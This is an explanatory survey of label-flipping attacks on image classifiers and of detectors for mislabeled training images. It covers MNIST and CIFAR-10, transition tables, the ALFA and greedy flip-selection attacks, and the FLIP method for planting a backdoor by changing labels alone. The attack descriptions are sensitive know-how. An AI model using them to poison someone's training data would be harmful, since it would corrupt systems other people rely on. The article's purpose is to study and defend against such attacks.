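# Detecting mislabeled training images: what label flipping does to image classifiers and how detectors compare

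## What is a mislabeled training image, and who puts it there?

A mislabeled training image is an image assigned to the wrong class in the data used to train an image classifier, such as a handwritten 4 labeled as a 9. Some of these errors are honest mistakes, while others are made by attackers, who can degrade a classifier or plant a hidden behaviour in it by changing only the labels. This is called label flipping. Detectors try to find the wrong labels in a training set, usually without any labels known to be correct for comparison. Researchers have built many detectors based on quite different principles, and which one works best depends a good deal on how the labels went wrong.

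A *flipped label* is a training label that an attacker has changed to a wrong class without changing the image. The broader term *mislabeled image* also covers honest errors. Researchers who study honest errors mostly use the term "noisy labels", while security researchers use "poisoning", though the two groups often work on the same problem.

### How a classifier learns from its labels

In supervised classification, somebody supplies a training set of images, each paired with a label from a fixed list of classes, and a neural network learns to reproduce the pairing. For each image, the network outputs one raw score, called a *logit*, per class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose an image of a 4 has logits of 6 for the class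 "4", 4 for "9" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The probabilities are then about 0.87 for "4" and 0.12 for "9", with the remainder spread over the other digits.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the assigned class. The image above has a loss of 0.14 with the label "4" and 2.14 with the label "9". Training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the average loss, and the procedure does not distinguish true labels from false ones.

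In fact the false one pulls harder. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, write out the step for the simplest classifier of this type, softmax regression, which has one row of weights per class. Up to a step size, each image shifts the row for a class by its own pixel values times a coefficient: 1 if the label names that class and 0 if not, minus the current probability. Under its correct label the example image raises the row for "4" by 0.13 times its pixels. Under the label "9" it lowers that row by 0.87 times its pixels and raises the row for "9" by 0.88. So once a classifier is fairly sure of an image, a wrong label pushes it more than six times as strongly as the right one would. (The last layer of a deeper network moves by the same rule, with the network's internal features in place of pixels.)

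The network's makers check what it has learned by measuring its accuracy on labelled images that they kept out of training, called the test set.

### MNIST

Much of the work on flipped labels uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a grid of 28 by 28 grey levels from 0 to 255, with a label from 0 to 9. The digits come from collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gathered them from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. MNIST's creators scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it by its centre of mass. Images of the same digit therefore tend to overlap, which matters for detectors that compare images with one another. No writer contributed to both the training set and the test set.

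The Census Bureau employees wrote more legibly than the students. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost procedure for making MNIST, traced its digits back to individual writers, and found that the employees' very clean images contribute little to the total test error. About half of the training images come from the students, and a wrong label is presumably harder to spot on those.

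Even so, MNIST's own labels are about as trustworthy as those of any dataset. NIST says the classifications in its full collection of handprinted characters were checked by hand, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that humans recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST. Classifiers also do well on them. LeCun and colleagues list test errors from 12% for a linear classifier to 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and 0.23% for a committee of 35 later ones. An experimenter can therefore treat the original labels as correct, flip some on purpose, and know which ones a detector should find.

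MNIST stores its images in one file and its labels in another, with one byte per label. Someone who can write only to the label file could relabel any 4 as a 9 by changing a single byte, and inspecting the image file would not reveal the change.

### Where wrong labels come from

Images can be mislabeled by accident, because people make mistakes and some images are ambiguous. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, point out that even standard collections such as CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet contain label errors. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous people do small tasks for small fees, labeled ImageNet's more than 14 million images by hand, so some errors are unsurprising. Honest mistakes tend to be between classes that look alike. For example, a tired annotator is more likely to mistake a 4 for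 a 9 than for a 0.

Wrong labels can also come from automatic labelling, where a program or another model assigns the labels. In *knowledge distillation*, for instance, a new "student" network trains on the predictions of an existing "teacher" network, so the teacher's mistakes become wrong labels for the student. A program's mistakes can be more regular than a person's, since the same fault recurs on every image that triggers it.

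In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) identify crowd-sourced annotation and shared teacher models as two common situations in which an outsider controls the labels but not the images. An attacker can exploit either one. An outside labelling firm has much the same control, since it labels images that the client already holds. Jha and colleagues add that crowd workers vary in quality and their labels are noisy anyway, so a colluding group can mislabel images on purpose without standing out.

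When Jha and colleagues trained a teacher model in the ordinary way to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, it did so 99.8% of the time, but a student trained on its labels for clean images did so only 0.2% of the time. To pass the behaviour on, the attacker had to design the labels for that purpose. A teacher can also supply "soft" labels, which give a probability for each class and leave an attacker more options than choosing one of ten digits. The detectors compared in the following sections mostly deal with ordinary labels that name one class.

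### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the attacker's power with two numbers. The write access *k* is the share of the training data whose labels the attacker controls, and the local budget *b* is the share of those labels that the attacker may change. Their product is the largest share of all labels that the attacker can falsify. A crowd worker who labels 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images (*k* = 0.1) and falsifies half of them (*b* = 0.5) produces 3,000 wrong labels, or 5% of the set.

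Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the training data and the model, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing, with a range of gray-box cases in between. Flipping labels at random requires no knowledge, though NIST warns that it may take a large percentage of bad examples to do general damage. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi instead assume an attacker who reads the model's parameters throughout training and chooses new flips at every round. They do so to match earlier work on stronger attacks, but the assumption does not describe a crowd worker who submits a batch of labels once. For an attacker with less knowledge, they suggest training a substitute model on whatever data the attacker can see.

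Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, take a middle position. Their attacker supplies only labels but has the training images and can train models on them. This assumption seems more natural for a crowd-sourced attack, at least where the workers see a good part of the data.

An attacker may want to cause general damage by making the classifier err so often that nobody can use it, which NIST calls an availability attack. Or the attacker may want one particular confusion, such as 4s read as 9s, with the other digits left alone so that overall accuracy hardly changes. This targeted flipping is aimed at a whole class, while NIST's narrower term "targeted poisoning" refers to a small number of chosen test images. The attacker may also want a backdoor, which makes the classifier assign a class of the attacker's choice to images that contain a trigger, such as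 a few altered pixels in a corner, and behave normally on all others.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels and leaving the training images unaltered. Jha and colleagues changed 1,000 of 50,000 labels, and the network learned to respond to a trigger that no training image contained. The attacker still has to add the trigger to an image once the classifier is in use, so they need some access to its inputs. NIST's account of backdoors, published two years later, is slightly too narrow because it has the attacker add the trigger to both the poisoned training examples and the test images.

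### How label flipping differs from tampering with images

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data by what the attacker modifies. Label flipping changes only the label. A *clean-label* attack perturbs the image, often too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves a label that still looks right. Most backdoor attacks change both the image and the label. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that started this line of work, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them as the target class.

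A defender can use a program to search for a stamped patch. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) observes that flipped labels introduce no strange-looking artifacts into the data. But each flipped label contradicts its image, a weakness that clean-label attacks lack. A person looking at a single mislabeled MNIST image and its label could usually spot the error at once, but checking all 60,000 pairs this way would be tedious.

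### Flip rates and the transition table

The *flip rate* is the share of all training labels that are wrong. Many papers call it the noise rate. It leaves out which classes turn into which, and for that researchers use a table with one row for each true class and one column for each assigned class. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image whose true class is $i$ carries the label $j$. Every row adds up to 1, and with perfect labels the diagonal would hold nothing but 1s. If $\pi_i$ is the share of images that truly belong to class $i$, then

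$$\text{flip rate} = \sum_i \pi_i\,(1 - T_{ii}).$$

Three simple patterns recur in experiments. In symmetric flipping a label changes to any other class with equal chance. In pair flipping a share of every class moves to one fixed neighbour, such as each digit to the next. Targeted flipping touches a single source class. On MNIST, where each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the images, they look like this:

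| Pattern | Row for true 4s | Row for true 7s | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 0.80 on "4", 0.022 on each other digit | 0.80 on "7", 0.022 on each other digit | 20% |
| Pair, 20% | 0.80 on "4", 0.20 on "5" | 0.80 on "7", 0.20 on "8" | 20% |
| Targeted, 20% of 4s to "9" | 0.80 on "4", 0.20 on "9" | 1.00 on "7" | about 2% |

The 4s are damaged equally in all three cases, but the flip rate in the last case is a tenth of that in the others. A low flip rate can therefore mean heavy damage to one class.

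The table also doesn't show which images within a class get the wrong label. Pickler and colleagues define the chance of a wrong label more generally, as $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the true class, $\tilde{y}$ the assigned one and $x$ the image itself. Leaving out $x$, as the table does, is harmless if the attacker picks images at random, but an attacker who can consult a model may not. Relabelling 1,000 random 4s as 9s produces the same table as relabelling the 1,000 4s that most resemble 9s, but the two attacks pose very different problems for a detector.

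### The detector's task

A detector receives the whole training set of pairs $(x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$ and must decide for each pair whether $\tilde{y}_i$ differs from the true class $y_i$, which it does not have. In the formulation of Pickler and colleagues, the detector first computes a *suspicion score* $S_i$ for every pair, where a higher score means the pair is more likely mislabeled, and then flags pairs with $S_i \geq \tau$ for a threshold $\tau$. The score may also depend on the other pairs, so the same image with the same label can get a different score in a different training set.

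One possible score is the *logit margin*, the logit of the best competing class minus the logit of the assigned class. For the image of a 4 above, the margin is 6 − 4 = 2 if the label is "9", and 4 − 6 = −2 if it is "4". A threshold of 0 would flag the image if it is labeled "9" and pass it if it is labeled "4". Lowering the threshold catches more wrong labels but also causes more false alarms. In practice, a defender may prefer to sort the images by score and recheck or remove as many of the highest-scoring ones as time and data allow.

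A defender who knew the flip rate could easily choose a good threshold, but real defenders rarely know it. Dey and Islam assume a defender who has the images and their labels, but no clean subset, no trusted test data and no knowledge of which classes the attacker chose. This defender can still run the images through a frozen encoder, a network trained earlier on other data that never receives the suspect labels. A clean sample would help, but Pickler and colleagues note that somebody would have to label it by hand, so they tune their own classifiers on data with the same errors as the training set. However, they let every detector flag exactly as many images as there are wrong labels, which makes the comparison between detectors fair but relies on a number that defenders normally don't have.

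An attack can also go unnoticed. NIST says that availability attacks usually show up in routine accuracy figures, because they degrade the model so much. A backdoor may not. The 1,000 labels flipped by Jha and colleagues lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean test images by only 1.8%, a loss that an engineer could easily attribute to ordinary annotation errors. Checking accuracy also requires a test set with correct labels, and a defender who bought the training and test labels from the same supplier can't assume the test labels are correct.

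## How do attackers choose which labels to flip?

The simplest attackers choose labels at random. A crowd worker who labels 6,000 MNIST images this way gets about one in ten right, leaving about 5,400 wrong labels. More deliberate attackers choose which class to change each label to. The most calculating also choose which images to relabel, usually after training their own models.

### Flipping without looking at the images

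Han and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, a paper on training with noisy labels, define symmetric and pair flipping by their transition tables. With $c$ classes and a flip rate of $\epsilon$, symmetric flipping has

$$T_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if } j = i \\ \epsilon/(c-1) & \text{if } j \neq i \end{cases}$$

Pair flipping has the same diagonal but puts the whole of $\epsilon$ on one neighbouring class:

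$$T_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if } j = i \\ \epsilon & \text{if } j = i+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last class wraps round to the first, so on MNIST some 9s become "0".

Targeted flipping changes one row of the table. If the attacker relabels a share $\rho$ of the source class $s$ as the target class $t$, then $T_{ss} = 1-\rho$ and $T_{st} = \rho$, and every other row keeps a 1 on the diagonal. The flip rate is $\pi_s\,\rho$, the source class's share of the dataset times the share of that class relabelled.

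The MNIST counts here assume 6,000 training images per digit. The real classes are uneven; *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) reports 6,742 images of 1 and 6,265 of 7. At a flip rate of 20%, symmetric and pair flipping each falsify 12,000 labels, or 1,200 per digit. Symmetric flipping spreads each digit's 1,200 over the nine other digits, about 133 to each. Pair flipping relabels all 1,200 as the next digit. An attacker who relabels 20% of the 4s as 9s also falsifies 1,200 labels, but makes no other flips. Even relabelling every 4 would flip only 10% of all labels.

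| Attack on MNIST | Wrong labels | 4s labelled "9" | Images labelled "9" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 12,000 | about 133 | 4,800 true 9s and 1,200 others, about 133 of each digit |
| Pair, 20% | 12,000 | 0 | 4,800 true 9s and 1,200 8s |
| Targeted, 20% of 4s to "9" | 1,200 | 1,200 | 6,000 true 9s and 1,200 4s |

The first two attacks leave 6,000 images under every label, so a defender who only counts class sizes won't detect them. Targeted flipping leaves 4,800 images labelled "4" and 7,200 labelled "9", which might raise suspicion if the classes ought to be equal. The attacker could restore the balance by also relabelling 1,200 true 9s as 4s, but that would double the number of flips.

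*Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) puts the highest usable flip rate at $(c-1)/c$ for symmetric flipping with $c$ classes, which is 90% on MNIST, and at 50% for pair flipping. Past that point the correct label is no longer the most common one for its own class, so training no longer favors it. *Co-Correcting* (2021), a study of medical images that also used MNIST, tested pair flipping at 45%, close to its limit. At that rate, 3,300 of the 4s keep their label and 2,700 become "5". Symmetric flipping at the same rate would also leave 3,300 correct but send only 300 to each other digit, so the correct label would outnumber the next most common label by 11 to 1 instead of 11 to 9.

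Pair flipping is usually justified as imitating annotators who confuse only very similar classes, and *Co-Correcting* repeats this justification. It fits MNIST poorly, since a digit rarely looks like the next one up. A person would more likely confuse 4 with 9, or 1 with 7. Pair flipping on MNIST is probably better understood as a test of concentrated errors than as a model of human ones.

### Clear images or ambiguous ones?

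These attackers don't need to look at the images. They choose labels to flip at random within a class, so their flips do less harm than they could.

The weight update described in the previous section suggests why. The lower the probability the model gives the wrong class, the more the wrong label changes the weights. If the model gives a scrawled 4 a probability of 0.6 of being a "9", the label "9" raises the weights for that class by only 0.4 times the image's pixel values. For a clear 4 with a probability of 0.02, the factor is 0.98. So an attacker who can flip only a few labels should apparently flip those of the clearest images, which an honest annotator would almost never mislabel.

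Researchers first worked out how to choose which labels to flip on *support vector machines* (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tried both random and deliberately chosen flips in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, flipping a well-chosen subset of labels harmed even learners trained to tolerate bad labels.

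In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) compared several ways to choose which labels to flip. A "nearest-first" attacker flips the labels of the images closest to the decision boundary, much as a careless labeller would, and a "furthest-first" attacker flips the labels of those furthest from it. For each strategy, they measured the share of training labels the attacker had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing, which is a 50% error rate for two equal classes.

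One of the ten data sets, gisette, consists of 4s and 9s taken from MNIST. With 200 training examples and a boundary that could curve, random flipping had to flip 38.7% of the labels, while furthest-first needed 28.4%. Nearest-first, which imitates honest mistakes, needed 70.8%, making it by far the least efficient of the three.

However, furthest-first flipping drove the error rate well above 50% on some data sets. This is a flaw in the attack because a two-class classifier that is wrong more often than right becomes useful again if someone reverses its answers. The rule is based only on the pre-attack classifier and doesn't account for how the boundary will move in response.

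### The two-level problem

To do better, the attacker has to predict what the defender's training will make of the flipped labels. That turns the choice into an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. In the version of Paudice and colleagues, the attacker has $m$ training images of two classes and may flip exactly $p$ labels. A list $u$ of zeros and ones marks the flips. The attacker then solves

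$$\max_{u}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(w_u, (x_j, y_j)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w_u = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w, (x_i, \tilde{y}_i(u))\big).$$

The right-hand part is the defender's ordinary training, which finds the weights $w_u$ with the lowest loss $\ell$ on the training set, including the flipped labels. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks the flips that give those weights the highest possible loss on $n$ correctly labelled validation images. Xiao and colleagues had posed much the same problem in 2012, but they let each label have its own cost. The attacker can then treat some flips as riskier than others, such as those on images that a supervisor is likely to check.

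Attackers can find the most damaging set of flips exactly only for tiny training sets, because the effect of one flip depends on all the others. Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by checking every combination, of which there are more than 7 × 10³⁰. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. For 12,000 flips among MNIST's 60,000 images, the number of combinations has about 13,000 digits.

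Attackers therefore approximate the most damaging set of flips. Xiao and colleagues' method, ALFA, looks for a set of labels that strongly contradict the original SVM's predictions but that an SVM trained on them would fit almost perfectly. Together, such labels move the decision boundary a long way. On gisette with the curved boundary, ALFA cut the share of flips needed from 28.4% to 17.8%. It also defeated a version of the SVM that Biggio and colleagues had designed to withstand random label errors.

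With a straight boundary, ALFA's calculations made little difference. Xiao and colleagues write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with either kind of boundary, but their own results don't support this for the straight one. At 200 training examples, ALFA beat furthest-first on five of the ten data sets, lost on four and tied on gisette, where both needed to flip 37.9% of the labels. With the curved boundary, ALFA won on all ten, presumably because a flexible classifier can bend around a few well-placed flips in ways that a simple rule doesn't take into account.

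Paudice and colleagues used a more direct approximation. Their attacker tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that raises the validation loss most. The attacker then repeats the search with that flip in place until it has made all $p$ flips. This is a *greedy* method because it takes the best next step and never goes back. Xiao and colleagues had dismissed greedy flipping as ineffective because any flip may change the classifier. That objection is weaker here because Paudice and colleagues retrain before judging each candidate, but the search can still miss two flips that do harm only in combination.

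By flipping 20 of 100 training labels, the attack raised a linear classifier's average test error on MNIST's 1s and 7s to 6.0 times its original value. The factor was 4.5 on a spam data set and 2.8 on a breast cancer data set.

The experiment used a small training set because the search requires so many training runs. With 100 images and 20 flips, the attacker trains the classifier 1,810 times. Searching for 12,000 flips on the full MNIST would take about 650 million training runs if there were only two classes. With ten classes, each step would have nine times as many candidates. This exact method is therefore not a serious threat to a large data set, and its results are best taken as a sign of how much harm a few flips can do to a small classifier.

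The attacker in this experiment also knows the learning algorithm, the loss, the features and every training image, and holds extra correctly labelled data. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but defend it as a worst case. Other attackers need less knowledge. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a method published in 2017 by Zhao and co-authors (not the team behind the 2025 survey of poisoning) that worked on several kinds of linear model without access to the model under attack. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) extended informed flipping from two-class linear classifiers to deep networks with many classes.

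### FLIP, a backdoor made only of labels

All of these attackers want the classifier to make mistakes on ordinary images, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor wants it to make mistakes when a trigger appears and hardly any otherwise. It is not obvious that flipping labels alone can achieve this, because no training image contains the trigger, so the attacker has no image in which to link the trigger to a wrong label.

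Jha and colleagues showed with their FLIP attack that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels. Choosing the labels is again a two-level problem. The attacker looks for labels that give a network trained on them both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, with a weight that sets how much clean accuracy counts relative to attack success. Solving this directly would require far too much computation, because it means tracing the effect of every label through the entire training run.

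The shortcut starts with an ordinary backdoor. The attacker privately trains a network on images that carry the trigger and records how its weights change during training. The defender never receives this network. The attacker uses it only as a guide when searching for labels on the *clean* images that would change the weights in nearly the same way. If the match were perfect at every step, training on clean images with these labels would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. In practice the match is approximate, but close enough to implant the backdoor.

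This is possible because training adds up the weight changes from many images. An image of a truck with the trigger and the label "deer" shifts the weights in a particular direction. No single clean image produces exactly that shift, but a suitable mixture of clean images with well-chosen wrong labels can come close.

The search produces soft labels, but most training sets need a single class per image. So the attacker ranks the images by the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class, then flips the labels of the top-ranked images. A detector's logit margin uses the same subtraction with the labels swapped.

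On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, Jha and colleagues used a faint wave pattern over the whole image as the trigger, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target. The attack success rate rose with the number of flipped labels, from 12.4% at 150 flips to 54.9% at 300, 87.2% at 500 and 99.4% at 1,000.

Two simpler attacks that chose images differently needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP to plant the backdoor, and by then clean accuracy had dropped sharply. One relabelled random trucks as deer, which is plain targeted flipping. The other relabelled the images that most resembled the trigger, pixel by pixel. Picking images that look like the trigger was hardly better than picking at random, so a defender couldn't expect to find FLIP's images by looking for the trigger pattern in them either.

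FLIP works less well with some triggers, networks and datasets. With a trigger of three altered pixels, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 29.9%. The same number of flips gave 69.5% with the wave pattern on a VGG network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the success rate levelled off at about 57%. Jha and colleagues did not test MNIST.

### Reproducing FLIP

Dey and Islam repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same type of network (a ResNet-32) and 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 99.7% of test images of trucks with the trigger as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. These results are close to those of Jha and colleagues, who had reported 99.8% of such images classified as deer and a clean accuracy of 89.87%.

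For this pair of classes, Dey and Islam used the flipped labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so the match confirms that those labels work but not that somebody else could produce them. The better evidence on that point comes from three further pairs, for which they generated the labels themselves. The undefended success rates were 99.4% for cars to trucks, 94.7% for dogs to cats and 94.4% for cats to dogs. (A network trained on correct labels already calls 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger cats, so a little of the dog-to-cat figure is ordinary confusion.)

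Jha and colleagues reached 99.9% with small high-contrast patches as the trigger, but Dey and Islam got only 32.4%. Dey and Islam put a patch in one corner of the image, while the original attack used all four, so their result isn't a fair test of the earlier claim. It suggests, though, that the success of a set of flips can depend heavily on the exact trigger.

Dey and Islam also counted the flips by original class and new label. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped images were trucks and 1,209 were relabeled "deer". In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 were dogs and 1,499 were relabeled "cat". This concentration results from the search, not from a rule, because the attacker ranks the whole training set together and gives each image whichever wrong class scores highest. A defender who assumes that all the flips share one source and one target would be nearly right about the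 dog-to-cat attack but would miss many flips in the truck-to-deer attack.

FLIP's transition table looks a lot like that of targeted flipping applied to about a quarter of one class. FLIP is much more effective because of how it selects images within that class, which the table doesn't show.

### How much does a FLIP attacker need to know?

The attacker needs the training images, a trigger and enough computing power to train networks. Knowing the defender's exact network seems to matter less. When Jha and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on labels designed for a ResNet-32, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time with 1,500 flips. Oddly, this is higher than the 82.4% they got with labels designed for the ResNet-18 itself. Success fell to 40% when the defender took a large network trained on other data and adjusted only its last layer. The attack depended more on how much of the training data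 the attacker had seen, and weakened steadily as that share shrank.

Access to the labels is probably the bigger obstacle. The 1,500 chosen images are scattered across the data set, and a crowd worker who labels a random tenth of it would receive only about 150 of them. Even the 150 highest-ranked flips gave a success rate of 12.4%. A worker could repeat the search on their own share of the images, but the attack suits a colluding group, or a firm that labels everything, much better than one dishonest annotator.

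### The attacks side by side

The flip counts below come from experiments with different aims and very different training sets, so they give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the attacks. For the two SVM attacks, the count is the number of flips that reduced the classifier to guessing.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | Labels flipped | Where the flips land |
|---|---|---|---|
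| Symmetric | The current labels | 12,000 of 60,000 (MNIST, 20%) | Evenly over all 90 ordered pairs of digits |
| Pair | The current labels | 12,000 of 60,000 (MNIST, 20%) | Random images of every digit, relabelled as the next |
| Targeted | The current labels | 1,200 of 60,000 (MNIST, 20% of one digit) | Random images of one digit, relabelled as one other |
| Furthest-first (Xiao and colleagues) | The training data and a classifier trained on it | About 57 of 200 (4s and 9s, curved boundary) | Images furthest from the boundary |
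| ALFA (Xiao and colleagues) | The training data and the learning method | About 36 of 200 (4s and 9s, curved boundary) | Images whose new labels look wrong to the old classifier but are easy for the new one to fit |
| Greedy (Paudice and colleagues) | The training data, the learning method and extra validation data | 20 of 100 (1s and 7s) | Mostly far from the boundary, as its designers expect |
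| FLIP (Dey and Islam's reproduction) | The training images and the trigger; the network type helps | 1,500 of 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 1,297 on trucks, and 1,209 relabelled as deer |

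## How much damage do flipped labels do to an image classifier?

The flip rate alone is a poor guide to the damage. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with about 89% of the labels wrong, and it still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. When Paudice and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a small set of 1s and 7s, a linear classifier made six times as many errors as before. Much of the difference depends on whether a classifier learns the most common label for each kind of image or the individual label of each training image.

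### The majority thresholds

A majority learner is a hypothetical classifier that sorts images into kinds, such as 4s with an open top, and gives every image of a kind the most common training label for that kind. If the attacker picks which images to mislabel at random within each class, every kind of 4 has the same share of wrong labels. The majority learner is then right as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong label, even if the wrong labels together far outnumber it.

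With $c$ classes and symmetric flipping at a rate $\epsilon$, the shares in the transition table put the correct label ahead when

$$1-\epsilon > \frac{\epsilon}{c-1}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \epsilon < \frac{c-1}{c}.$$

For ten digits, this is the 90% limit mentioned earlier. At a flip rate of 80%, 1,200 of 6,000 images of a 4 keep their correct label and about 533 get each of the other nine labels, so the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other.

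For pair flipping, the condition becomes $1-\epsilon > \epsilon$, which gives the 50% limit. A majority learner would classify every digit correctly with 49% of labels flipped, but would classify every digit as the next one with 51% flipped. With targeted flipping, the 50% limit applies only to the source class. On MNIST, an attacker could make this learner classify every 4 as a 9 by flipping slightly more than 5% of all labels.

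In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that some neural networks reach the 90% limit without any special protection. Their theorem covers networks whose class-probability estimates become exact as the training set grows without end, so it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Flipped labels can do a great deal of damage when the flip rate is near the limit. Suppose the training set has only 11 images of some kind. With pair flipping at 20%, most of those 11 labels will be wrong about 1% of the time. At 45%, which is still below the limit, this happens 37% of the time. With 1,001 images of that kind, it happens less than 0.1% of the time at the same 45% rate.

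### What memorisation costs

A *one-nearest-neighbour* classifier labels a new image by copying the label of the most similar training image. On MNIST, that image nearly always shows the same digit, so the copied label is wrong about as often as the training labels are. The classifier therefore loses roughly one point of accuracy for each point of flip rate, even when few labels are flipped.

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) reports the long-known result that, with two classes and a very large training set, a nearest-neighbor classifier's error on clean test labels equals the flip rate $p$. The better-known formula, $2p(1-p)$, which Cover and Hart published in 1967, gives the error when the test labels are as unreliable as the training labels, because the copied label and the test label then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. At a flip rate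 of 20%, this measured error is 32%, so a classifier that is right 80% of the time would appear to be only 68% accurate.

The table shows what would happen on MNIST to a majority learner and to a memoriser that are both otherwise perfect.

| Attack | Flip rate | Majority learner, all digits | Memoriser, all digits | Majority learner, 4s | Memoriser, 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
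| Symmetric, 80% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Pair, 45% | 45% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Pair, 55% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Targeted, 20% of 4s | 2% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| Targeted, 60% of 4s | 6% | 90% | 94% | 0% | 40% |

Memorising is usually worse, but past the threshold it does less harm, because it preserves whatever correct labels remain.

Neural networks can behave much like a learner that memorises its training labels. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled a share of one CIFAR-10 class as another and trained a large network until it fitted every training label. They then counted how many test images of the first class the network assigned to the second. The count rose almost in step with the share of flipped labels, whereas for a learner that predicts the majority label it would have jumped from none to all at 50%.

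In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. These flips made up only 3% of all labels. The trained network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects but still classified most of the other animals correctly, even though the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats. A simpler fully connected network did not confine the errors to cats, which Nakkiran and Bansal attribute to its inability to tell cats from dogs. So the errors from flipped labels seem to stay within the affected group only if the network can distinguish that group from others.

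### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

The same network can learn the majority label early in training and memorise individual labels later. The arithmetic of the loss may explain why. If 6,000 images of the digit 4 undergo symmetric flipping at 20%, 4,800 keep the label "4" and 1,200 are spread about evenly across the other nine labels. If the network can't yet tell one 4 from another and gives them all the same output, its average loss on them is lowest when its probabilities match the label shares, which are 0.80 for "4" and about 0.022 for each other digit.

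When the network gives "4" a probability of 0.8, the pushes on the weights for "4" cancel out. The 4,800 correct labels each push up with a coefficient of 0.2, and the 1,200 wrong labels each push down with a coefficient of 0.8, so both totals are 960. "4" is still the most probable class, so the network classifies every 4 correctly despite the bad labels.

Further training can lower the loss only by separating the 1,200 wrongly labelled images from the rest. Nothing about the digits distinguishes those images, so the network has to fit accidental details, such as a stray pixel or an odd slant. This memorisation harms the classifier because test images share some of those details.

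In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks on the result. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, memorised all the random labels and scored 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 85.75%. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

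They also mixed true and random labels in varying proportions. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The usual precautions against overfitting did not reliably prevent this. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception still fitted random labels, but AlexNet, an older convolutional network, did not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result is still hard to reconcile with classical theory. In that theory, a learner should generalise well only if it can't fit arbitrary labels, but these networks can fit them and still generalise well when the labels are correct.

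The clearest evidence on the order of learning comes from Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. In a small synthetic task, they trained a network to predict a constant from noisy targets and tracked its error. The test error quickly fell close to the best possible value. Once the training error dropped below the level that the noise alone would explain, the test error began to rise and kept rising until training ended.

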